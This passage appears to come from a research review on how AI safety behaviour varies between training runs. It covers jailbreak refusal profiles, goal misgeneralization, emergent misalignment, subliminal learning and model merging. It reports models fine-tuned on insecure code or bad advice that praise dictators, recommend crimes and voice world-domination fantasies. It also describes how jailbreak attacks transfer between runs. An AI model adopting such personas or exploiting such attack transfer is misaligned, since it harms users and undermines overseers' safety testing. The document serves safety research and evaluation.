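The models improved throughout, even while they were becoming less alike. Suppose the next word is certain to be "Paris", and two models that predict from word frequencies alone both give it a probability of 0.001. If one later gives it 0.5 and the other 0.1, both have improved, but their predictions now differ much more.

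Runs of larger models became similar again faster, while runs of the smallest model ended about as far apart as they had started. Predictions of rare tokens were less alike after training than before it. The five seeds included one of the two outliers at the largest size, so normal runs of that size may be more alike than the averages suggest.

Jailbreak prompts are often unusual text, so models from separate training runs might differ more on them than on ordinary text. Researchers can't test this with the PolyPythias models, because those models have no safety training.

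### Separating the pretraining run from its data

Chang and colleagues tested models that had learned to refuse. They used DataDecide, a public collection with three pretraining runs for each of 25 data recipes. A data recipe is a body of text together with the choices of how to filter and mix it. Each model has about a billion weights and trained on 100 billion tokens. The experiment worked as follows:

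1. Post-train each of the 75 base models twice on the same data, which includes safety examples, changing only the order of the examples. This gives 150 models.
2. Collect 20 responses from each model to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts.
3. Use a separate model, WildGuard, to label each response as a refusal or a non-refusal.
4. Record the share of non-refusals for each prompt. The full list is the model's non-refusal profile.
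5. Correlate the profiles of every pair of models.

Twenty responses give only a rough estimate of each share. If a model answers a prompt half the time, the observed share has a standard error of 11 percentage points, so even two identical models would not correlate perfectly. Chang and colleagues therefore divided the observed correlation $r$ by a measure of each model's reliability:

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{\rho_A\,\rho_B}}, \qquad \rho = \frac{2h}{1+h}$$

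Here $h$ is the correlation between two halves of one model's responses, with ten responses per prompt in each half. The second formula estimates how well two full sets of 20 would correlate. If $h$ is 0.896, the reliability $\rho$ is 0.945. In one recipe the researchers studied more closely, reliabilities were about that high, and two models from the same pretraining run had an observed correlation of 0.930. Dividing this by 0.945 gives a corrected correlation of 0.984.

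They also checked the method on pairs that should be nearly identical. They repeated the post-training of twelve models from the same base model and the same seed, changing only how the GPUs divided the work. The corrected correlation between each model and its repeat averaged 0.9999.

### What a new pretraining run changes

The table gives the average corrected correlations. The last three columns cover the recipe that the researchers studied more closely, using four post-training seeds per run.

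| What differs between the two models | All 25 recipes, 1B | One recipe, 1B | One recipe, 300M | One recipe, 150M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training seed only | 0.984 | 0.985 | 0.981 | 0.988 |
| Pretraining run | 0.811 | 0.814 | 0.770 | 0.784 |
| Pretraining run and data recipe | 0.779 | – | – | – |

The square of these correlations is the share of variation in one profile that another can predict. This share is 97% for two models from the same pretraining run, 66% for separate runs on the same data, and 61% for separate runs on different data. The order was the same in all 25 recipes. Correlations were at least 0.966 for every pair from the same run and at most 0.863 for pairs from different runs.

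The small effect of the data depends partly on which recipes the study included. One recipe kept only the top 3% of documents ranked by a filter for educational text. Its models had an average correlation of 0.647 with models from other recipes, compared with 0.794 between its own runs. Larger changes to the data could therefore matter much more than the average results indicate.

Some prompts are harder than others for every model to refuse, and without this shared difficulty the correlations between separate runs would be even lower. Chang and colleagues removed much of this difficulty for 1,212 prompts, each combining one of 300 requests with one of 91 jailbreak templates, by subtracting the average effect of each request and each template. Separate runs on the same data then had a correlation of about 0.42, while models from the same run stayed near 0.95.

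Many jailbreaks still carry over between training runs. Chang and colleagues took the 10% of prompts that worked best on one model and tried them on a model from a separate run on the same data, which answered them only about 7% less often. For about 0.2% of prompts, or seven per pair of models, one model answered at least nine times in ten and the other at most once in ten.

The ranking of attacks carried over less well. The most successful of the 91 templates was the same for 67% of pairs of models from one pretraining run, but for only 27% of pairs from separate runs on the same data. When one template was 10 to 20 percentage points ahead of another on one model, the order reversed on a model from a separate run a quarter of the time. A red team (a group that attacks a model to find its weaknesses) can therefore expect strong attacks to remain fairly strong on the next run, but their order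 may change.

The profiles were distinctive enough to identify a pretraining run. The researchers took two models from each of the 75 runs, matched each second model to the most similar profile among the first models, and identified the correct run every time. With only 50 random prompts, they were right 98% of the time. They matched models from a new run to the correct data recipe in only 24 of 50 cases.

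These results may be specific to refusals or to this kind of training. Chang and colleagues cite earlier work on BERT in which changing the pretraining seed added less disagreement on ordinary tasks than changing the fine-tuning seed. But the pattern does not seem to depend on one set of safety examples. When Chang and colleagues used other public safety data on one recipe, the difference between pairs from the same run and pairs from separate runs was 0.178, compared with 0.175 before.

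It's also unclear how the effect changes in much larger models. Between 150 million and a billion weights, the same difference fell from 0.204 to 0.171 by WildGuard's refusal labels, but rose from 0.064 to 0.165 by its separate labels for harmful answers. This is hard to settle because repeated pretraining takes so much compute. Chang and colleagues used about 745 GPU-hours for one run with a billion weights, and they cite a set of runs with 7 billion weights that took about 15,000 GPU-hours each on an older chip.

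### Running the same seed again

Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with the same seed, bit-identical starting weights and the same data order. After post-training, models from these three runs had an average correlation of 0.844, much closer to the 0.814 for runs from different seeds than to the 0.985 for models from a single run. Small differences in GPU arithmetic had made the weights diverge by the first training step, which is consistent with the sensitivity that Kwok and colleagues found in small image classifiers.

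Even the small advantage of sharing a seed is uncertain. The first repeat had a correlation of 0.839 with the original run, only slightly above its average of 0.828 with the two runs from other seeds. On harmless prompts, where a refusal is a mistake, runs from the same seed were less alike (0.819) than runs from different seeds (0.851).

Two further runs tested the parts of the seed separately. One shared only its initial weights with a given run, and the other shared only its data order. Sharing either part had no detectable effect. The average correlation was 0.822 for pairs that shared initial weights, 0.822 for pairs that shared data order and 0.823 for pairs that shared neither.

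Differences in GPU arithmetic therefore mattered far more in pretraining than in post-training, where the repeated models were almost indistinguishable. A developer who keeps the base model's weights can repeat the post-training and expect nearly the same non-refusal profile. Keeping only the seed and the data is enough only if the pretraining run is exactly repeatable.

### Whether the labels created the difference

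WildGuard often labelled refusals as answers. Two of the researchers checked 383 responses from across the 150 models by hand, without knowing which model each came from. After weighting the sample to represent all the responses, the non-refusal rate was 30% by their labels and 55% by WildGuard's. Correcting for these errors lowers the average non-refusal rate in the study from 52.8% to 27.8%.

Labelling errors could also inflate the correlations. Two models from one pretraining run often write nearly the same response, so WildGuard might make the same mistake on both. To test this, the same two researchers labelled 1,200 responses from four models, with three responses per model to each of 100 prompts. The models came from two pretraining runs, with two separate post-training runs from each.

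| Labels | Same pretraining run | Separate runs, same data | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.635 | 0.479 | 0.156 |
| WildGuard | 0.773 | 0.570 | 0.203 |

These correlations are lower than the earlier ones because they are based on only three responses per prompt and are not corrected for sampling noise. The human labels confirm that models from the same run are more alike, but the size of the difference is uncertain (95% interval 0.036 to 0.294). WildGuard may exaggerate this difference somewhat. A second labelling model, Qwen3Guard, gave similar correlations across all 150 models: 0.987 for models from the same pretraining run, 0.842 for separate runs on the same data and 0.815 for separate runs on different data.

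### Why the overall rate gives a different picture

Correlation measures how closely the patterns of two profiles match, regardless of their average levels. Suppose model A answers three prompts 10%, 30% and 50% of the time, and model B answers them 30%, 50% and 70% of the time. Their profiles have a correlation of 1, although B answers each prompt 20 percentage points more often. A third model with rates of 50%, 30% and 10% has the same average as A, but its profile has a correlation of −1 with A's because the pattern is reversed.

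The choice of data had a larger effect on the average level than on the pattern. After correcting for WildGuard's errors, Chang and colleagues divided the variance in the models' overall non-refusal rates into three parts:

- 49% came from the data recipe.
- 32% came from the pretraining run within a recipe.
- 19% came from the post-training seed.

Data can therefore have a large effect on how often a model fails even if it has little effect on which prompts succeed. But the shares are uncertain. The 95% interval for the data recipe's share runs from 12% to 70%. With Qwen3Guard's labels, the shares were 23%, 49% and 28%, which makes the pretraining run the largest source.

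### How many runs a comparison needs

The shares show how well a few models can represent their data recipe. Let the total variance be 1, so the pretraining run contributes 0.32 and the post-training seed 0.19. With $n$ pretraining runs and $m$ post-trainings of each, the standard error of the recipe's estimated rate is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.32}{n} + \frac{0.19}{nm}}$$

With one model, the error is $\sqrt{0.32 + 0.19} = 0.71$ in units of the total standard deviation across models. With six models, from three pretraining runs with two post-trainings each, it falls by roughly half, to $\sqrt{0.32/3 + 0.19/6} = 0.37$. The table applies the same formula to other designs.

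| Pretraining runs | Post-trainings of each | Standard error, WildGuard shares | Standard error, Qwen3Guard shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| 12 | 1 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

Two pretraining runs with one post-training each give a better estimate than one pretraining run with four post-trainings, because repeating the post-training can't average out the effect of the pretraining run. However, an extra pretraining run takes far more compute than the extra post-trainings.

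On WildGuard's uncorrected scale, an estimate from one model has a standard error of 3.44 percentage points. Using three pretraining runs with one post-training each reduces it to 1.99, and reducing it to 1 point would take about 12 such pretraining runs. With fewer than eight pretraining runs, no number of post-trainings would reduce it to 1 point.

These errors are large compared with the differences between recipes. The recipe's share of 0.49 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.70, almost the same as the error from using one model. If both are normally distributed, the chance that one model from each of two recipes puts the recipes in the wrong order is

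$$\frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\left(\frac{0.71}{0.70}\right) \approx 25\%$$

Chang and colleagues found that 23.4% of such comparisons gave the wrong order, judged against the average of all six models per recipe. By the same formula, three pretraining runs with two post-trainings each would lower the chance of a wrong order to about 16%.

The extra runs matter only for conclusions about a training recipe or a future model. A developer who wants to know how often one finished model answers these prompts can test that model directly. With 20 responses to each prompt, sampling adds an error of about 0.15 percentage points, although labelling mistakes can add much more.

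### Changing only the fine-tuning seed

Safety behaviour also varies between runs when developers adapt a finished model. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned two open models on two sets of harmless instructions, using five seeds for each combination. They tested the models on 440 unsafe requests and recorded the share each model fulfilled. Fine-tuning raised that share substantially for all four combinations, but the size of the increase depended on the seed. In the most extreme case, the share was 73% with one seed and 82% with another.

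Part of that nine-point range is sampling noise, because the models sometimes gave different responses to the same request. If each score came from one response per request, its standard error would be at most about 2 points, and noise alone would typically spread five scores over up to 5 points. Nine points is also the largest range the researchers found, so a typical range would be smaller. Fraser and colleagues recommend repeating both the fine-tuning and the test before claiming that one model or safety method is better than another.

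### Changing only the end of pretraining

Differences in refusal can also stay hidden until a later stage of training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026), Lu, Tang and Cavallaro split a partly trained OLMo 2 model with a billion weights into six branches. They trained each branch on 500 million tokens of a different kind of text, about 1% as many tokens as the model had already seen. All six then received the same fine-tuning on instructions and safety examples, followed by the same training on human-style preferences for helpful answers.

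One branch ended pretraining on ordinary web text and the other on safety-related text. After the first stage of post-training, they differed by about one percentage point on refusals, general ability and following instructions. Preference training then lowered the refusal rate on harmful requests by 32.2 points in the web branch and 24.0 points in the safety branch. These are averages over three seeds.

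The same happened with a different second stage, in which the models learned to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Both branches learned the task equally well, but refusal fell by 16.9 points in the web branch and 6.1 in the safety branch. Neither second stage was meant to change refusals.

The order of the text mattered as well as its content. Lu and colleagues trained two more branches on the same safety text and web text in opposite orders. Refusals fell by an average of 21 points when the safety text came last and 36 points when it came first. The safety branch also refused more harmless requests, so its advantage came partly from a general tendency to refuse.

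The effect may be much smaller in fully trained models. When the split came after about 4 trillion tokens instead of 49 billion, the safety branch's advantage shrank from 9.1 points to about 0.5. The advantage also nearly disappeared when the branches split early but trained separately on only 5 million tokens, so the size of the final window relative to earlier training seems to matter. Still, two checkpoints with matching refusal rates may not keep matching after the same further training, so developers should compare them again after the last training stage.

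### Adding loss barriers to the comparison

Chang and colleagues measured behaviour and some distances between weights, but they did not measure loss barriers, and distance alone is a poor guide to whether a barrier exists. Their post-trained models and prompt-by-prompt labels are public, as are the DataDecide base models, so other researchers could measure the barriers without pretraining new models.

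A simple comparison of barriers and profile similarity across all 150 models would provide little evidence about whether barriers predict behaviour. Models from the same pretraining run have more similar profiles than models from separate runs. Barriers are also probably low within a run and high between runs before matching. The two measures would therefore be related even if barriers predicted nothing about behaviour beyond the effect of shared training history.

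Comparing only separate runs on the same data would be more informative. The 25 recipes provide 75 such pairs of base models, and the correlations between their post-trained versions range from 0.716 to 0.857. Researchers could match each pair, accounting for the rotations and attention symmetries of transformers, and measure the remaining barrier on text not used for the matching. If pairs with lower barriers also had more similar non-refusal profiles, the barrier would help predict safety behaviour.

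A spawning experiment could then show how much pretraining models must share to refuse similar prompts. Researchers would split a pretraining run at several points, give every copy the same post-training, and measure the barrier and the correlation between non-refusal profiles for each split. If some splits produced no barrier but a correlation well below 0.98, models with no barrier between them could still fail on different prompts. The three public mid-training runs of OLMo 2 1B already provide one late split for such a test.

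## Judging whether a learned goal would recur in another run

Developers who find that a trained system pursues the wrong goal need to know whether retraining would produce the same goal. In experiments with small game-playing agents, some goals recur in nearly every run, while others change with the seed. In language models, the closest evidence comes from narrow fine-tuning that causes broad misbehaviour, but most of those runs share a base model, so they provide little evidence about what a new pretraining run would do.

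### Defining a goal by behaviour

A learned goal, in the behavioural sense, is what a system reliably works toward when several goals that fit its training would lead to different actions. This definition doesn't depend on whether the system has desires or on what happens inside the network. Identifying a learned goal requires unfamiliar situations, because in training all these goals lead to the same actions.

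Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, studied agents that learn from rewards in simple video games. In one, CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of each level and is rewarded only for reaching a coin, which during training was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, still avoiding enemies and obstacles. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue something other than the rewarded goal.

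Their formal definition compares two explanations for the agent's path $\tau$ through a level. One is that the agent is pursuing some reward, and the other is that it is following a fixed rule with no aim. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little of the intended reward and, on average,

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

where the left side is the path's probability under the first explanation and the right side its probability under the second. The researchers could calculate these probabilities only in a tiny grid world, so in CoinRun they judged the goal by experiment.

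Running to the end of the level is consistent with at least two goals, moving right and reaching the end wall. To separate them, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall. It ran straight through all 114 times it got there, which favours moving right. But the part of the agent that predicts future reward gave its highest value to positions just before the wall. Two parts of an agent can therefore generalize differently even within one run, so there may not be a single goal to look for in another run.

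### Retraining the agents

Langosco and colleagues report that the behaviour was consistent across several seeds, although they don't give separate figures for each seed in the main text. Other researchers found the same goal in agents they trained themselves. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) saw the agent run to the end and typically ignore the coin. In *CoinRun* (2023), a retrained agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, barely more than a baseline agent's 55.50%. Both figures are high because an agent can bump into a coin in its way.

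Changing the training levels had a much clearer effect. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin at a random position in 2% of them. Shah and colleagues found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to collect them anywhere.

In a maze game, by contrast, agents trained with different seeds learned different preferences. Langosco and colleagues had trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of the trials that offered a fair choice, so it seemed to have learned to pursue colour rather than shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, built a simpler maze that cut training from 40 hours to 40 minutes, and trained 100 agents that differed only in their seeds. Most strongly preferred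 the yellow gem to the red line. But when the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line and others still chose the gem. Most agents in both groups reached their targets efficiently.

The explanation is that computers store yellow as a mixture of the red and green channels, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line through either one. An agent that relies on the green channel tends to pursue a green line, and one that relies on the red channel tends to prefer the gem. On a plain black background, agents split roughly evenly between a red line and a green line, though many showed no strong preference. Their preference between the red and green lines accounted for 56% of the variation in how they chose between the yellow gem and the red line, so something besides colour also differed between runs.

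Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 512 agents to reach a white line, which is visible in all three channels. Only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A developer who had trained ten agents would probably not have seen that goal.

The results from the two games may differ because a goal recurs when it is clearly easier to learn than the alternatives. Moving right is simple and works in every CoinRun training level. In the other game, the red and green channels identify a yellow line about equally well, so chance determines which one the agent learns to use.

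### Path dependence

Hebbar and Hubinger (2022) discuss this question for trained networks in general in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*. They define path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behaviour to the details of its training. If it is high, the mechanisms that form early vary from run to run and persist to the end, so one run is weak evidence about the next. If it is low, training reaches much the same result regardless of those details. The result then depends on the data and on the training method's inductive biases, its built-in tendency to find some solutions rather than others, so the same goal should recur.

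Chance differences between runs early in training could plausibly persist or disappear. A feature that a network learns early can reduce the error so much that there is little pressure to learn an alternative, which would make those differences permanent. But a late change such as grokking can replace early mechanisms with better ones and remove the differences. Hebbar and Hubinger are mostly agnostic about which is more common, so Hubinger's essay *How likely is deceptive alignment?* estimates the risk of deception separately for each case.

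Hebbar and Hubinger also distinguish two kinds of consistency. A goal is consistent over time if a checkpoint from the middle of training predicts the final model, and consistent between runs if one finished model predicts another. High path dependence suggests that goals will be consistent over time but not between runs. That would help developers who test a model during training, but not those who want to rely on tests of an earlier model. Hebbar and Hubinger leave open whether the two kinds of consistency trade off. A goal could also form early and be the same in every run.

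### Which side the connectivity evidence supports

Each of the main findings about connectivity seems to favour one side, but none of them is strong evidence about goals.

| Finding | Side it seems to favour | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Low-loss curves join separately trained networks | Low path dependence | Training may never move along the curve |
| Copies that split early end with a barrier between them | High path dependence | Networks in different basins may pursue the same goal |
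| A barrier remains after matching separate runs | High path dependence | The search may have missed a better match |
| Matching removes the barrier between separate runs | Low path dependence | Networks with different goals may both have low loss, as may their mixtures |

Hebbar and Hubinger list the abundance of low-loss paths as a possible reason for low path dependence. If such paths join all good solutions, training might leave a solution it reached by chance and move to one that its biases favour. But the drift that Di Carlo and colleagues observed along these paths suggests that training may be unable to follow them from one solution to another.

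Kirk (2023) argues in *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning* that a training process is roughly path-independent if it always produces linearly connected models. Fine-tuned copies of BERT often had loss barriers on the straight line between them, whereas he took copies of RoBERTa, which was pretrained for longer, to be connected. He infers that large language models will fine-tune in a path-dependent way because they are far from fully trained when pretraining stops, and that longer pretraining would reduce this dependence.

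Later evidence weakens that prediction. Kwok and colleagues found that longer pretraining raised the barriers for OLMo-1B, and Juneja and colleagues found barriers of similar size in RoBERTa and BERT. The first step of the argument also fails whenever two goals fit the training data equally well, as with the earlier pair of models that each relied on a different input.

A barrier measured on training data can't show whether two agents learned the same goal. In CoinRun's original training levels, an agent that moves right and an agent that seeks the coin both collect the reward. Average reward on those levels therefore measures how well the agents and their mixtures play, but not which goal they pursue. To identify the goal, researchers have to move the coin and record where each agent goes.

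### Emergent misalignment from one seed to the next

Emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad behaviour causes broad misbehaviour, is the best-studied test of recurrence in language models. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning models on insecure code. The models then praised dictators and recommended crimes in answer to unrelated questions, as Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. The effect largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course. The training examples don't determine how a model should answer unrelated questions, so different runs could in principle generalize differently.

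Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment on twelve open models with two seeds each. They fine-tuned each model on insecure code and, separately, on secure code. Both versions completed 240 sentence openings three times, and another model rated the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. The table shows how much worse the insecure version scored. An asterisk marks statistically significant differences.

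| Model | Seed 100 | Seed 200 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion weights) | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 2.06* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base (671 billion weights) | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 | 1.00* |

Two models therefore met the researchers' standard for emergent misalignment with both seeds, and three met it with only one seed. The paper's table lists the other seven as never showing emergent misalignment, although the text gives the number as six.

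Describing the middle group as misaligned "on one seed only" exaggerates the difference between runs. All five models scored worse after training on insecure code with either seed. Llama's 0.99 missed significance while Qwen's 1.02 reached it, so the label can depend on noise in the scores. The size of the effect varied between seeds, roughly doubling for Llama and tripling for the smallest model, but two seeds are too few to estimate how much it would vary in general.

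The timing also varied. In runs of about 40 steps, Qwen3-235B's last checkpoint without significant misalignment was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other. If training had stopped at step 20, only the second run would have looked misaligned, even though both eventually became misaligned.

Schreiber and Goldstein found emergent misalignment with both seeds only in models with more than 200 billion weights. That limit seems specific to insecure code. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) produced emergent misalignment in four models with 7 to 27 billion weights by training them on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. Between 17% and 35% of the models' answers to open-ended questions were misaligned. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the effect was highly sensitive to seemingly minor properties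 of the training data, so a failure to reproduce it may be due to the data rather than the seed.

### Trying to reach a different outcome

Researchers have also tried to steer training toward a different result. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one 32-billion-weight Qwen model on risky financial advice, using different learning-rate schedules. In some runs they repeatedly raised the rate after it had fallen, which might push the model into another low-loss region. They looked for any run that learned the bad advice at least as well as another run but behaved better elsewhere.

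With 24 test questions, the largest such difference was 16 to 17 points on a 100-point scale. It shrank steadily as the researchers added questions. On 320 questions about harm, it was 1.5 points for alignment and 2.1 for harmlessness, and on 200 everyday questions it was about 4. Most of the apparent variety therefore came from using too few questions. How well a run had learned the bad advice predicted its misalignment better than its schedule did.

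This is evidence for low path dependence within one model and one dataset. Zhang and colleagues did not measure barriers, and they note that the runs may have stayed in one minimum or reached several that all produce misalignment. Models with similar overall rates of misbehaviour can also differ greatly in how often they show each kind, as *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found by tracking eight kinds.

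### Shared directions inside one base model

Separate fine-tunes also resemble each other internally. According to Vetter and colleagues, a 2025 paper by Soligo and colleagues found that fine-tuning on different subjects leads to similar directions for misalignment, where a direction is a pattern of neuron activity that researchers can add or remove to change a model's behaviour. Nadaf compared three fine-tunes of a 14-billion-weight Qwen model, trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. They shared a direction with a similarity of 0.90, against a baseline of 0.11.

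Nadaf's other experiments suggest that such directions exist in the original model before any harmful fine-tuning. He ran the original Qwen model twice on identical responses, once with an instruction describing the speaker as reckless and once as cautious. The differences in activity between the two runs gave a small set of directions that was similar across four subjects. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero across three seeds, while removing random ones made no difference. Adding them to the original model raised the rate to as much as 45.4%. The removal was not precise, however, because it also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour.

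These results explain why fine-tunes of one base model go wrong in similar ways, because they start with the same directions already in place. Agreement between them is weak evidence about a new pretraining run, since even three fine-tunes of one model sample pretraining only once. Chang and colleagues found that refusals depend far more on the pretraining run than on the post-training seed, which is a reason for caution in generalizing from such agreement.

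Vetter and colleagues come closer to testing recurrence across pretraining runs, since their four models came from three families. They used sparse autoencoders to find the features that misaligned fine-tuning strengthened or weakened. In all four models, features for jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play became stronger, and features for refusal and the assistant's identity became weaker. But they sorted the features by hand from short descriptions, used only one seed, and found that most of the changed features were unrelated to alignment.

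The features with the strongest effects also differed between models. The strongest feature in Gemma 3 made the model describe itself as a harmful assistant and propose cruel plans. Three strong features in Gemma 2 produced fantasies of ruling the world, rigid rules about gender and calls for mass mobilization. The evidence supports a shared tendency toward villainous roles better than a single recurring goal.

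### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Subliminal learning is another way to test what separate training runs have in common. In the original experiments (Cloud and colleagues, 2025), a teacher model was given an instruction such as "You love owls" and then continued lists of numbers. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers then discard every answer that contains anything but numbers and fine-tune a student on the rest, without the instruction. The student often names the owl as its favourite animal if it starts from the same base model as the teacher.

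Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about shared starting weights. As Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) summarise it in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, training on the teacher's outputs moves such a student in a direction aligned with the teacher, under suitable conditions. A calculation for one small step shows why. Suppose both models start at $\theta_0$, and the teacher's training changes its weights by a small amount $\Delta_T$. For a given input, let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights at $\theta_0$. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about $J\Delta_T$. If the student takes a gradient step of size $\eta$ to reduce half the squared difference, its weights change by

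$$\Delta_S = \eta\, J^\top J\, \Delta_T, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \eta\, \|J\Delta_T\|^2 \ge 0$$

The student never moves against the teacher's change, and it moves partly in the same direction unless that change left the output for this input unaltered. This holds even if the input has nothing to do with owls. If the teacher had taken a gradient step to lower some loss, the student's small step would tend to lower that loss too.

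With different starting weights, the student has a different $J$, and its outputs differ from the teacher's for many reasons besides the trait, so the product can have either sign. The theorem then neither guarantees transfer nor rules it out. It also doesn't directly cover a teacher whose trait comes from an instruction, because that teacher's weights haven't changed. For those cases, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that the student learns an internal direction that imitates the instruction.

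*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) connects subliminal learning to the spawning experiments of Frankle and colleagues. If training on similar data isn't enough to create the same links between a preference and particular numbers, two networks must start out very similar to form them. On this view, failed transfer between separately trained models suggests that part of their internal structure is accidental.

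Some cross-model controls fit this account. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen model that was good at counting letters wrote answers to ordinary instructions. After training on such answers, a student from the same base model rose from about 27% to 59.8% on letter counting. A student from another family, Nemotron, scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for a control. Nemotron could learn the task, since it reached 80.9% when trained on it directly.

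Tang and colleagues found transfer, though weaker, where earlier work had found none. They fine-tuned small teachers to prefer an animal, trained students on the teachers' numbers, and compared these students with controls. The table shows how many students gave the animal a higher probability than every control did, and the typical gain among those students.

| What teacher and student share | Pythia-160M: students above every control | Median gain (points) | OLMo-1B: students above every control | Median gain (points) |
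|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 | 86% | 9.6 |
| Initial weights only | 47% | 6.0 | 37% | 2.1 |
| Data only | 16% | 1.9 | 48% | 3.4 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 | 37% | 2.5 |

Transfer was strongest within one pretrained model, but neither shared weights nor shared data was necessary. Shared data means the same text order for Pythia and the same collection of text for OLMo. In Pythia, sharing the initial weights helped more than sharing the data order, even after an entire pretraining run. OLMo did not show this pattern, so neither kind of sharing helps more in general.

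A trait may also fail to transfer between two models because of how the student was trained, not because the models lack shared structure. Feng and colleagues trained students on 25,800 number lists from a teacher instructed to love cats. A student whose weights could all change freely named the cat 3% of the time, while one whose weights could change only in a very simple way did so 87% of the time.

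The practical concern for developers is that a new model trained on an old model's outputs may inherit a trait that an independent run would not produce. Zhang and colleagues guarded against this by adding two sets of human-written chemistry answers to their fine-tuning data, and both sets still caused broad misalignment.

### Evidence that would show recurrence

To find out whether a goal recurs across pretraining runs, researchers would have to repeat the pretraining, or use public models for which someone has already done so. A convincing experiment could work as follows:

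1. Take several base models pretrained on the same data with different seeds, and check that no model learned from another's outputs.
2. Choose a training task that at least two goals fit equally well, and write the tests that separate them before training begins.
3. Train each base model on the task with several seeds.
4. Measure skill and choice separately, so that a weak model doesn't pass for one with a different goal.
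5. Compare the variation between base models with the variation between repeated trainings of one base model.

If the models made the same choices across many kinds of test, the goal would appear to come from the data and the training method. Repeating the experiment with slightly different data would show which of the two mattered more. Researchers could also measure the loss barriers between the base models and check whether those barriers predict which runs share a goal.

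The number of runs limits what even a perfect result can show. Suppose all $n$ independent runs learn the same goal. The largest share $p$ of future runs that could learn another goal, at 95% confidence, satisfies $(1-p)^n = 0.05$:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

Suppose a goal appears in all $n$ independent training runs. At 95% confidence, the share of runs that would lack the goal could still be as high as 95% when $n$ is 1, 63% when $n$ is 3, 26% when $n$ is 10, and 5% when $n$ is 59. Extra fine-tunes of the same base model don't count toward $n$.

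Even if all ten PolyPythias runs of one size learned the same goal, a substantial minority of other runs could still learn a different one. The choice of PolyPythias models also matters, because Tang and colleagues found that the versions released as having different initial weights all started from the same ones. They had to pretrain two new models to compare different initial weights.

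## Merging safety-tuned models and checking the result

Merging can restore safety that a language model lost in fine-tuning, but it can also make a safe model less safe. You can't tell which has happened from the loss barrier between the original models. In one experiment, moving a chat model a tenth of the way back toward its base model barely changed how well it followed instructions, but removed nearly two-thirds of its improvement on a toxicity test. A developer therefore has to test the merged model itself, with separate tests for capability and safety.

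### Task vectors and the merging formula

Most merges of language models combine task vectors. If $\theta_0$ stands for the base model's weights and $\theta_i$ for those of a fine-tuned version, then

$$\tau_i = \theta_i - \theta_0, \qquad \theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \sum_i w_i\,\tau_i$$

The coefficient $w_i$ sets how much of each task vector to add. One task vector might come from training on mathematics and another from safety training. Merging is very popular because it takes only arithmetic, with no training data or gradient steps. *When Skills Meet Safety* (2026) reports tens of thousands of such merges on public model hubs.

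If two coefficients add up to 1, the merged model lies on the straight line between the two members:

$$\theta_0 + (1-\lambda)\,\tau_A + \lambda\,\tau_B = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_A + \lambda\,\theta_B$$

A model soup of two networks is a merge of this kind, but developers often add each vector at closer to full strength. With both coefficients at 1, the merged weights are $\theta_A + \theta_B - \theta_0$. These weights are generally not on the line between A and B, so a barrier test on that line does not evaluate the model the developer plans to use.

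Large coefficients are risky in themselves. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) took the vector that turns Google's base model Gemma-3-12B into its instruction-tuned version and added it to the base model with coefficients above 1. As the coefficient rose from 1.1 to 2.0, accuracy fell from 75.4% to 10.3% on an instruction-following test and from 55.1% to 0.6% on hard mathematics problems.

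### How three merging rules handle conflicts

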